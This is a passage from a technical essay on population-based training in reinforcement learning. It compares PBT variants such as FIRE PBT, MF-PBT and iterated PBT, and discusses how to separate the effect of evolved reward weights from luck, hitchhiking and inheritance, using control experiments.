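This assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one that improves faster will end up better. For curves that never reach a common level, Dalibard and Jaderberg also assume that gains shrink steadily as training continues.

Besides the ImageNet result, FIRE PBT learned faster and reached higher scores than PBT and random search on two simulated walking tasks, Ant and Humanoid, with three runs per method. Those runs used 50 workers, including 14 evaluators. Training lasted 6 billion steps in total, and parent networks trained for a billion steps before an evaluator could test them. Dalibard and Jaderberg chose this delay by looking at how long the greedy group took to settle.

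The method needs a fairly large population. In Chebykin and colleagues' tests with a population of only eight, it did worst of the five PBT variants, probably because the groups were too small. Doulazmi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it has no public code and its paper omits some details.

FIRE PBT would not fully solve the football example either. An evaluator would take a network trained on weights B and continue training it on weights A, which the greedy group selects. This can show that training on B helps later training on A, but not that the player should have stayed on B. The win rate under B also violates the assumption that gains shrink, since it rises by two points, then five, then eight. In competitive games, the score would have to be measured against fixed opponents.

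### MF-PBT: several intervals at once

MF-PBT lets some agents train for longer before judging them, instead of predicting how they will do. Doulazmi and colleagues split their 32 agents into four groups of eight and compared the agents within each group every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps, depending on the group. Within each group, the top quarter replaced the bottom quarter as usual.

The third quarter of each group could take over better agents from other groups, under different rules for the two directions:

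- If an agent from a slower group is better, the faster group copies its network and its settings. The better score is a sign that the faster group has been too greedy.
- If an agent from a faster group is better, the slower group copies only its network, and gives it the settings of the slower group's own best agent.

The second rule lets the slow groups benefit from quick progress without copying a learning rate that is already too low. A version that copied the settings in both directions did worse, as did one without any exchange between groups.

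MF-PBT had the highest score on all five tasks and beat random search by 34 per cent on Humanoid and 36 per cent on Walker2D. It also matched or beat ordinary PBT with each of the four intervals, so the designer doesn't have to find the best interval first. It takes no more training steps than PBT with the same number of agents.

The designer still has to choose the range of intervals. When Doulazmi and colleagues used 6, 12, 24 and 48 million steps instead, the results were slightly better on Hopper and Walker2D but much worse on Humanoid. Reducing the population from 32 to 16 also made performance much worse on Humanoid, and a population of eight would leave two agents per group.

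In a reward search, a network copied without its reward weights would have outdated value estimates, just as it would after a mutation. The rule also protects only the settings, so if a fast group has settled on a narrow style of play, copying its networks can still spread that style to the slow groups.

### Restarts with growing intervals

Chebykin and colleagues designed iterated PBT for small populations that can't be split. It starts with an interval between selections of 1 per cent of the run. When progress stalls, it restarts the population with an interval twice as long, and repeats this until the training budget runs out. The short intervals pick up quick gains, and the longer ones allow time for slow improvements to show before selection.

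The method restarts if the best score, after smoothing, does not rise for three comparisons in a row. It also restarts if the gain over the last 15 comparisons is smaller than one standard deviation of the scores since the previous restart. Neither test requires the designer to know what a good score is.

At a restart, the program first copies the best networks over the others. It then gives half of the population new random networks. In the other half, it multiplies every parameter by 0.2 and adds a tenth of the matching parameter from a new random network, which keeps some of what the agent has learned but makes it easier to learn something different. The program also gives half of the members random new settings and uses a statistical model to choose settings for the rest, based on how well the descendants of earlier starting settings did in the long run.

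Chebykin and colleagues tested this method on four image-classification and four robot-control tasks, with a population of eight and eight repetitions. On average, it did much better than five earlier versions of PBT with untuned intervals. It also significantly beat four of the five when they used the best of four intervals for each task, which took four times the computation. The fifth, BG-PBT, scored slightly higher, but not significantly so. Restarts with a constant interval did much worse than restarts with a growing one, so the longer intervals were important to the gain.

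The restarts discard a lot of training. That is tolerable for a single robot that can relearn quickly, but in a competitive game, restarts would turn the whole population into weak opponents. The interval may also not grow much. An example run on Humanoid had three stages, so its last interval was only 4 per cent of the run, less than the 10 to 33 per cent that suited ordinary PBT on that task.

A schedule found by a less greedy search still may not be reusable. When Chebykin and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on the schedules they had found, the image classifiers did as well as the originals, but the typical score on Humanoid fell from 9,272 to 6,939. The score for ASHA, which stops weak runs early, fell similarly, from 8,241 to 6,197, so much of the loss may come from the instability of reinforcement learning and from having picked the best of several runs originally.

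### From learning rates to reward weights

None of these experiments tuned the relative weights of reward terms. Dalibard and Jaderberg tuned the learning rate and, for the walking tasks, a limit on how far the policy can move in one update. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and momentum. In the robot tasks for iterated PBT, Chebykin and colleagues tuned nine settings, including the discount factor and a multiplier on the whole reward, which leaves the ratios between terms unchanged. The conclusion that PBT chooses reward weights too greedily is therefore an inference from how selection works.

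The entropy cost in Doulazmi and colleagues' experiments comes closest to a reward weight, because it acts much like the weight on an exploration bonus. They chose it because lowering it often brings immediate gains. However, they tuned it together with the learning rate and published example schedules only for the learning rate, so the results do not show how much harm a falling entropy cost did.

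Greedy selection probably affects most reward weights less than it affects learning rates. Lowering the learning rate gives a quick gain in almost any task, so greedy selection consistently pushes it down. Neither raising nor lowering the weight on tagging an opponent or returning a flag gives such a reliable gain. Reward weights also mutated slowly in Capture the Flag and football, whereas the learning rates in the ImageNet search could double or halve in one step.

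When reward weights mutate slowly, the risk from short-sighted selection is greatest at the start of the run. If PBT mostly selects among the starting weights, early comparisons determine which ones survive, and these comparisons favour weights that help an untrained agent improve quickly. Liu and colleagues' football population had some protection, because no agent could copy another during the first 2 billion of its 50 billion frames.

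Short-sighted selection on other settings can also spread poor reward weights. Suppose a football player with poor reward weights has just had its learning rate cut. Its win rate jumps, and other members copy its network along with its reward weights. Giving all members the same fixed learning-rate schedule removes this effect, but the search can then no longer match the learning rate to each set of reward weights.

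A designer can test during a run whether selection looks too short a way ahead. Halfway through, they could copy one network six times, keep the current reward weights in three copies, and double the weight of one term whose benefit appears late in the other three. All six then train without copying or mutation, and play the same fixed opponents after one, three and ten selection intervals. If the copies with the doubled weight are behind after one interval and ahead after ten, the interval is too short for that term. With intervals of 1,000 games, as in Capture the Flag, each copy plays 10,000 games, and the six together use 13 per cent of the training that one agent received in that project. Three copies on each side will reveal only a large difference, and the result may change later in the run.

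## Separating the effect of reward weights from luck and inheritance

A population can finish a run with strong agents and reward weights far from their starting values even if the reward weights contributed nothing. In 2017, Jaderberg and colleagues attributed PBT's gains to selecting settings, spending more computation on promising networks, and adapting the settings during training. Copying promising networks can produce a better agent on its own, and that agent's reward weights will survive with it whether or not they helped.

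### Weights that spread with a strong network

In the copy step, an agent takes another agent's reward weights along with its network. Suppose one football player in a population of 30 learns early how to turn with the ball because of a lucky series of games. It also has a weight of 6 on a reward term that has no effect on how well anyone plays. Other players copy its network because it wins, and they copy the weight of 6 with it. Soon every player has a weight close to 6, and a plot of the run looks like strong selection for a large weight.

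In PBT, a reward weight can become common because it is copied along with a useful network, learning rate or other reward weight. Biologists call this hitchhiking when it happens to a gene that sits next to a useful one.

Inheritance alone can have a large effect. If the starting weights range from 0.1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, the typical weight is about 1. When the descendants of one starting agent take over, the population's typical weight moves to that agent's value, which has a 50 per cent chance of being above 3.2 or below 0.32. Out of 13 weights with no effect, six or seven would therefore seem to rise or fall at least threefold, before any mutation.

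Mixing settings, as Liu and colleagues did in their football runs, weakens the link between settings and network, because each setting has only a 50 per cent chance of being copied along with the network. But the settings that the weaker player keeps are now paired with a much stronger network. At the next comparison they are credited with that network's success, although the player using them has just lost.

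*Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) copies networks between agents but leaves each agent's settings fixed. Its nine agents trained for 30,000 episodes between comparisons, and an agent took over another's network only if a t-test on the last 3,000 episodes showed that the other was better. This rule prevents a setting from spreading just because it was paired with a strong network, but it also prevents good settings from spreading.

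Another approach is to judge settings by improvement, as PB2 does by training its model on changes in score. A member that inherits a strong network then gets credit only for what it adds. However, a change in score is harder to measure than a single score, because both of the scores being compared contain errors. If a network was copied partly because of a lucky score, its next score will probably be lower, and the new settings will look worse than they are.

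### Measurement error and lucky training

A simple model separates the reasons why a member might score well:

$$S_i = \mu + r_i + a_i + \varepsilon_i$$

S is member i's measured score, and μ is the population's average. The effect of the member's reward weights is r, and ε is the measurement error. The term a covers everything else that makes the member stronger or weaker, including the network it inherited, its learning settings and its luck during training.

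Measurement error alone can produce an apparent winner, even over many games. Suppose 30 identical agents, each with a true win rate of 50 per cent, play 1,000 independent games each. The standard error of each measured win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the best agent's measured win rate will be about 53 per cent. If that agent plays another 1,000 games, its expected win rate is 50 per cent. Games against the same few opponents are not fully independent, which makes the real error larger.

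Luck during training is different because it makes some agents actually stronger than others. Two agents with identical reward weights start from different random parameters and meet different situations, so one may discover a good tactic that the other never tries. More test games will only confirm that it is better. But a new agent trained on the same weights with a different random seed (the number that determines all the random choices in a run) will not have the same luck.

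Suppose that differences in reward weights contribute a standard deviation of 2 points to the members' win rates, measurement error contributes 1.6, and inheritance, learning settings and luck in training together contribute 5. If these three sources are independent and roughly normal, the best of 30 members will appear about 11.5 points above average. Each source contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance, so on average the reward weights account for only 1.5 points, measurement error for 0.9, and the other factors for the remaining 9.1.

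Playing a million test games would remove the 0.9 points but would not reduce the 9.1. Similarly, a t-test in the copy rule can show that another network is better, but not that its reward weights made it better.

Only new training runs can separate the effect of the weights from luck and inheritance, and they need many repetitions. With a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds, a designer would need to train about 17 agents on each of two sets of weights to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference. With five agents on each set, the difference would have to be about 10 points.

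How researchers report results can add to the problem. Doulazmi and colleagues give each method the score of its best agent out of 32. This is a fair way to compare PBT with a random search of the same size, because both benefit equally from picking the highest of 32 noisy scores, but it favours both over a single agent. Even so, a single agent with default settings scored higher than PBT on Walker2D, averaging 4,261 after a billion steps, compared with 3,870 for the best of 32 PBT agents.

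### Copying with no tuning at all

Doulazmi and colleagues also measured how much a population gains from copying alone. They trained 32 agents with the default learning settings and a fixed reward. At each comparison, weak agents copied the networks of strong ones, without any mutation. A control group of 32 agents trained with the same settings but never copied each other. Each version ran with seven seeds.

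On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, PBT that only copied agents and tuned nothing beat the independent agents. Its results on both tasks got worse when Doulazmi and colleagues let it tune the learning rate and the entropy cost. On HalfCheetah, the tuned population still reached 5,143, compared with 4,262 for a single agent with the default settings. That comparison alone could make the tuning look helpful, even though copying without tuning did better.

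In other cases, copying alone could make PBT perform worse than the independent agents. MF-PBT, which uses several selection intervals, improved results significantly without changing any settings. Doulazmi and colleagues conclude that a "non-negligible share" of the gains from population-based methods is due to lucky exploration, and they call for a fuller study of where the gains come from.

Copying helps because one lineage can accumulate the luckiest gains from every interval of training, while an independent agent has to be lucky in every interval by itself. As an invented example, suppose 32 agents have the same settings, and each interval adds an average of 30 points to an agent's score, with a standard deviation of 10 due only to luck. After ten intervals without copying, the average agent has gained 300 points and the luckiest about 365. If every agent instead copies the best one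 after each interval, the final winner will have gained about 507.

The example assumes that lucky gains last and that the copies later have independent luck. Real agents can all end up with the same tactic, which may leave no room for further improvement. Still, a search over reward weights also gets this benefit from copying, whether or not the weights matter.

### Eight learners or one with less training

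Another hidden cause appears in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026), which compared several methods for training agents on a series of changing tasks. One method used a population of eight PPO agents. The worst fifth regularly copied networks from the best fifth, but the settings never mutated. The eight agents took turns training to keep their total compute equal to that of one ordinary PPO agent, so each made only an eighth of the updates.

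The population had the best balance between learning new tasks and remembering old ones of any reinforcement learning method in eight of 18 test settings. Nisioti and colleagues then looked for the reason. It was not variety, because the members became near copies of one another within a few tasks. So they trained a single PPO agent with an eighth of the updates and no population at all. The table shows how well the agents learned each task in a sequence where the tasks differed by a fixed shift in what the agent observed. An untrained network scores 0 and the best method in each column scores 1:

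| Training | Acrobot | MountainCar | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PPO agent, all updates | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| The same, in the population's training program | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| One PPO agent, an eighth of the updates | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| One PPO agent, a tenth of the learning rate | 0.91 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Eight PPO agents with copying | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The single agent with less training did about as well as the population. On Acrobot and MountainCar, ordinary PPO gradually loses its ability to learn new tasks, and making fewer updates slows that loss. Much of the population's apparent advantage therefore came from dividing the compute by eight.

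Copying did matter on HalfCheetah, which takes many updates to learn. The single agent with an eighth of the updates scored 0.77 and 0.58 in two settings, while the population scored 0.98 and 0.82.

These agents faced changing tasks, and nobody tuned their rewards, so the results are little guide to how well a reward search would work on one game. But they show that a control has to match the amount of training each member gets as well as the total compute. Without the single agent given an eighth of the updates, the results would have seemed to show that a population helps agents keep learning.

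### When the search ends before the training does

Once the members are near copies of each other, the reward search has little left to compare. The agents may still improve for a long time because training continues, so a rising score does not show that the search is still working.

Chance alone can reduce a population to a single family. In a population of 30 where six members copy six others at each comparison, a single family will remain after about 100 comparisons on average, even if all 30 are equally good and their ranking is random. Real differences in strength make this happen much sooner.

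Suppose each reward weight has a 5 per cent chance of mutating after a copy, as in Capture the Flag. Two members picked at random will differ by an average of about one mutation in any given weight, or about 20 per cent. At the start of the run, the same weight typically differed between two members by a factor of four or five. Comparing two members over 1,000 games gives a standard error of 2.2 points for the difference between them, and a 20 per cent change to one of 13 weights will rarely have an effect that large. Selection among the remaining sets of weights is therefore close to random.

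A designer can monitor the population's diversity by tracking how many of the starting agents still have descendants and the spread of each reward weight across the population. When a weight's spread is no wider than one mutation step, the population no longer contains meaningfully different values of that weight.

Some changes to the loop keep more variety. *IMPALA* (2018) describes a version of PBT that allows no copying for the first 20 million frames, because very fast early adaptation had reduced diversity. After that, each setting has a 33 per cent chance of changing at every comparison, even if the agent has not copied another. These random changes increased diversity, but they affect only the settings, so the networks can still become alike.

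Bringing back old agents works less reliably. Doulazmi and colleagues tested a version of PBT that stores the 16 best agents seen so far and returns them to the population after every 50 comparisons. This helped on Hopper, where it let the population recover from occasional collapses. On Humanoid, the stored agents soon all used the same strategy, so bringing them back added nothing new. Slower or separate groups protect variety by limiting how fast one family can spread, and they also reduce short-sighted selection.

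### What three football runs can show

Because the members of a population copy each other, their converging on a weight is no evidence that the weight is good. It is much better evidence if separate populations converge on the same weight. Liu and colleagues applied this idea in 2019 by repeating one of their football experiments with three seeds to find out which settings mattered.

They reasoned that if a setting has little effect on performance, other settings will determine which agents survive, and its final value will differ between runs. A setting that evolves the same way in every run probably matters. The learning rate of the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, tended to fall in all three runs, and the entropy cost also evolved consistently. From this they concluded that performance was more sensitive to the critic's learning rate than to the policy's.

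They name only these three settings in their discussion and draw no conclusion about reward weights. This support therefore does not extend to the changes in those weights as the players progressed from chasing to passing.

The reasoning is sensible, but three runs is a small sample. A weight with no effect has a one in four chance of moving in the same direction in all three. In a search over 13 reward weights, about three would do so by luck if none had an effect. With eight runs, the chance for each weight falls to one in 128.

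A consistent change across runs also shows only that the runs share a cause, which may not be a lasting benefit. Greedy selection consistently lowers learning rates, even when a higher rate would give a better final result. Mutations that multiply by 0.8 or 1.2 push every setting slightly downwards in every run.

Weights that differ between runs can still matter, because two populations may have the same priorities even if every weight in one is ten times the corresponding weight in the other. Comparisons across runs should therefore use the ratios between weights.

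### Six controls and what they would mean

No single experiment separates all these causes, but six controls together come close. "Similar" in the table means similar to the full search, in which the reward weights mutate and agents copy one another according to the final measure:

| Control | If the result is similar | If the result is clearly different |
|---|---|---|
| Copying with the reward weights frozen | Copying, varied partners or learning settings explain the gain | Evolving the weights helped, or the frozen weights were a poor choice |
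| Mutation without selection | The weights would have moved that far anyway | Selection moved the weights, directly or by hitchhiking |
| New agents trained from scratch on the final weights | The final weights are good from the start and reusable | The weights suit only a late stage, or the original agent was lucky |
| New agents trained on the whole reward schedule | The schedule is reusable | The original agent owed some of its strength to luck or copying |
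| Random search with equal compute | Trying many starting weights explains the gain | Copying, mutation or both made a difference |
| Several independent populations | The search gives repeatable results | The outcome depends on luck |

The first control needs a fair set of frozen weights, because almost any search will beat a careless first guess. The best hand-tuned weights are a stronger test, and the final weights of an earlier search are stronger still. The learning settings should evolve in both versions. The Capture the Flag project had a control of this kind, with the game's default points as the frozen reward, but those points covered fewer events than the evolved reward did.

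A variation on this control separates the effect of choosing good starting reward weights from the effect of changing them later. Each member starts with random reward weights and passes them on with its network, but they never mutate. If this version does as well as the full search, the gain came from finding a good starting set.

Part of the second control needs no training. The designer takes the record of which agent copied which, gives each starting agent a random value for an imaginary reward weight, and passes that value down through the recorded copies, mutating it at the rate used in the run. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how far a weight with no effect would have moved in that run, including by hitchhiking. If a real weight moved further than 95 per cent of the imaginary ones, selection probably acted on it. But with 13 weights, there is nearly an even chance that at least one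 will pass this test by luck, even if selection acted on none of them.

To find out how undirected changes in the reward weights affect the agents, the designer has to train a population in which the copy step picks donors at random rather than by the final measure. If those agents also beat agents with fixed weights, varying the reward may be useful in itself, perhaps because it produces more varied partners.

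The original winner is the wrong baseline for new agents trained on the final weights or on the schedule, because it was selected as the best of many. When Chebykin and colleagues retrained Humanoid agents, scores fell by about a quarter both for schedules from their own method and for settings from a search that copies no networks. A fall of that size therefore does not prove that the original result depended on inheritance. The useful comparison is between groups of new agents, for example five trained on the evolved schedule, five on the final weights and five on hand-tuned weights.

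Reconstructing the schedule requires tracing the final agent's ancestry. If the final agent copied a second agent at step 300 million, and the second had copied a third at step 120 million, the schedule consists of the third agent's reward weights up to step 120 million, the second agent's up to step 300 million, and the final agent's own after that. Both *IMPALA* and Doulazmi and colleagues trace ancestry this way. Tracing is possible only if the program saved every member's weights at every comparison, because copying overwrites them.

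In a competitive game, the new agents may learn nothing under any reward if they face the original population's final agents from the start. The test is fairer if they face opponents saved at the same stage of the original run, and every group should face the same opponents.

A schedule can still fail with a new agent that learns more slowly than the original. Suppose the original player could find the ball after 50 million steps, when its reward for doing so began to fall. A slower learner on the same schedule would lose that reward before it had learned the skill. This failure would show that the schedule's timing does not transfer, but the weights may still have been right for the agent that evolved them.

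### A schedule that worked for new networks

The best precedent for reusing a schedule comes from image classification. In *Population Based Augmentation*, Ho, Liang and colleagues (2019) used PBT to decide how to alter training images, such as by rotating them or inverting their colours. These alterations, called augmentations, help a network classify images it has not seen. PBT tuned 60 settings, which controlled how often and how strongly to apply each kind of alteration.

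Ho and colleagues trained 16 small networks for 200 passes through 4,000 images. After every three passes, they replaced the bottom quarter with copies of the top quarter and mutated the copies' settings. They then discarded all 16 networks and used only the schedule of settings to train new, mostly much larger networks on the full set of 50,000 images, with five random starts for each type of network. Some of these networks trained for 1,800 passes, so they stretched the schedule to fit.

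No network from the search was kept, so the new networks could not benefit from inheritance. They did about as well as networks trained with AutoAugment, an outer-loop search that trained around 15,000 small networks. By Ho and colleagues' count, their search took less than 1/500 as much training.

They also tested whether the schedule mattered as a sequence. These are the error rates for one type of network:

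| Augmentation for the new network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Standard flips and crops plus Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image | 3.08% |
| Final settings of the schedule from start to finish | 2.76% |
| A random moment of the schedule for each batch of images | 2.89% |
| The stages of the schedule in shuffled order | 2.66% |
| The full schedule | 2.58% |

The final settings alone gave about 60 per cent of the improvement. When held fixed, they did worse than the full schedule on all five types of network, so the earlier stages probably contributed something. Evidence that the order matters is weaker. Ho and colleagues call the loss from shuffling significant, but in a single run the shuffled stages came within 0.08 points of the full schedule, whose results had a standard deviation of 0.06.

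The random-search comparison used 250 small networks with random fixed settings and another 250 with random schedules. The best random trial approached the result of a single search with 16 networks only after more than 250 trials. The small networks from the search had also benefited from copying, so this comparison probably overstates how much better the evolved settings were. The tests with new networks do not have this problem.

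Ho and colleagues also report that results could vary considerably between PBT runs, probably because each run explores a small part of the range with noisy mutations. Training five new networks on each schedule shows that the schedule is reliable, but not that another PBT run would find one as good.

Reward schedules may be harder to reuse than schedules of image-classifier settings. A classifier trains on the same images whatever its settings, but an agent's rewards change what it does and therefore what data it trains on next.

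*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids inheritance with an outer-loop search that trains a new agent from scratch for each candidate reward schedule. A schedule is a list of 15 numbers that describes how the weights of three reward terms change during training. Its score is the agent's result on the task's own sparse reward over 50 episodes.

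Luck remains a factor, however, because every agent trains with the same random seed. A small change in the reward can alter the course of training, so some schedules will do well by chance, and 15 generations of selection will favour them. Researchers should use the winning schedule to train several agents with other seeds before crediting it.

### Where to start

The controls require very different amounts of compute. For a population of 30, the simulation with imaginary weights takes almost none, and training three groups of five new agents takes half as much as the original search. Each control population takes as much as the original search. Running three populations each of the full search, frozen rewards and random search would take as much compute as 270 full training runs.

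Few projects can afford that, but a smaller network or a simpler version of the game may be enough to learn whether evolving the weights helps at all. If there is money for only one extra full-size population, the best choice is one with frozen rewards, because copying alone can produce large gains.
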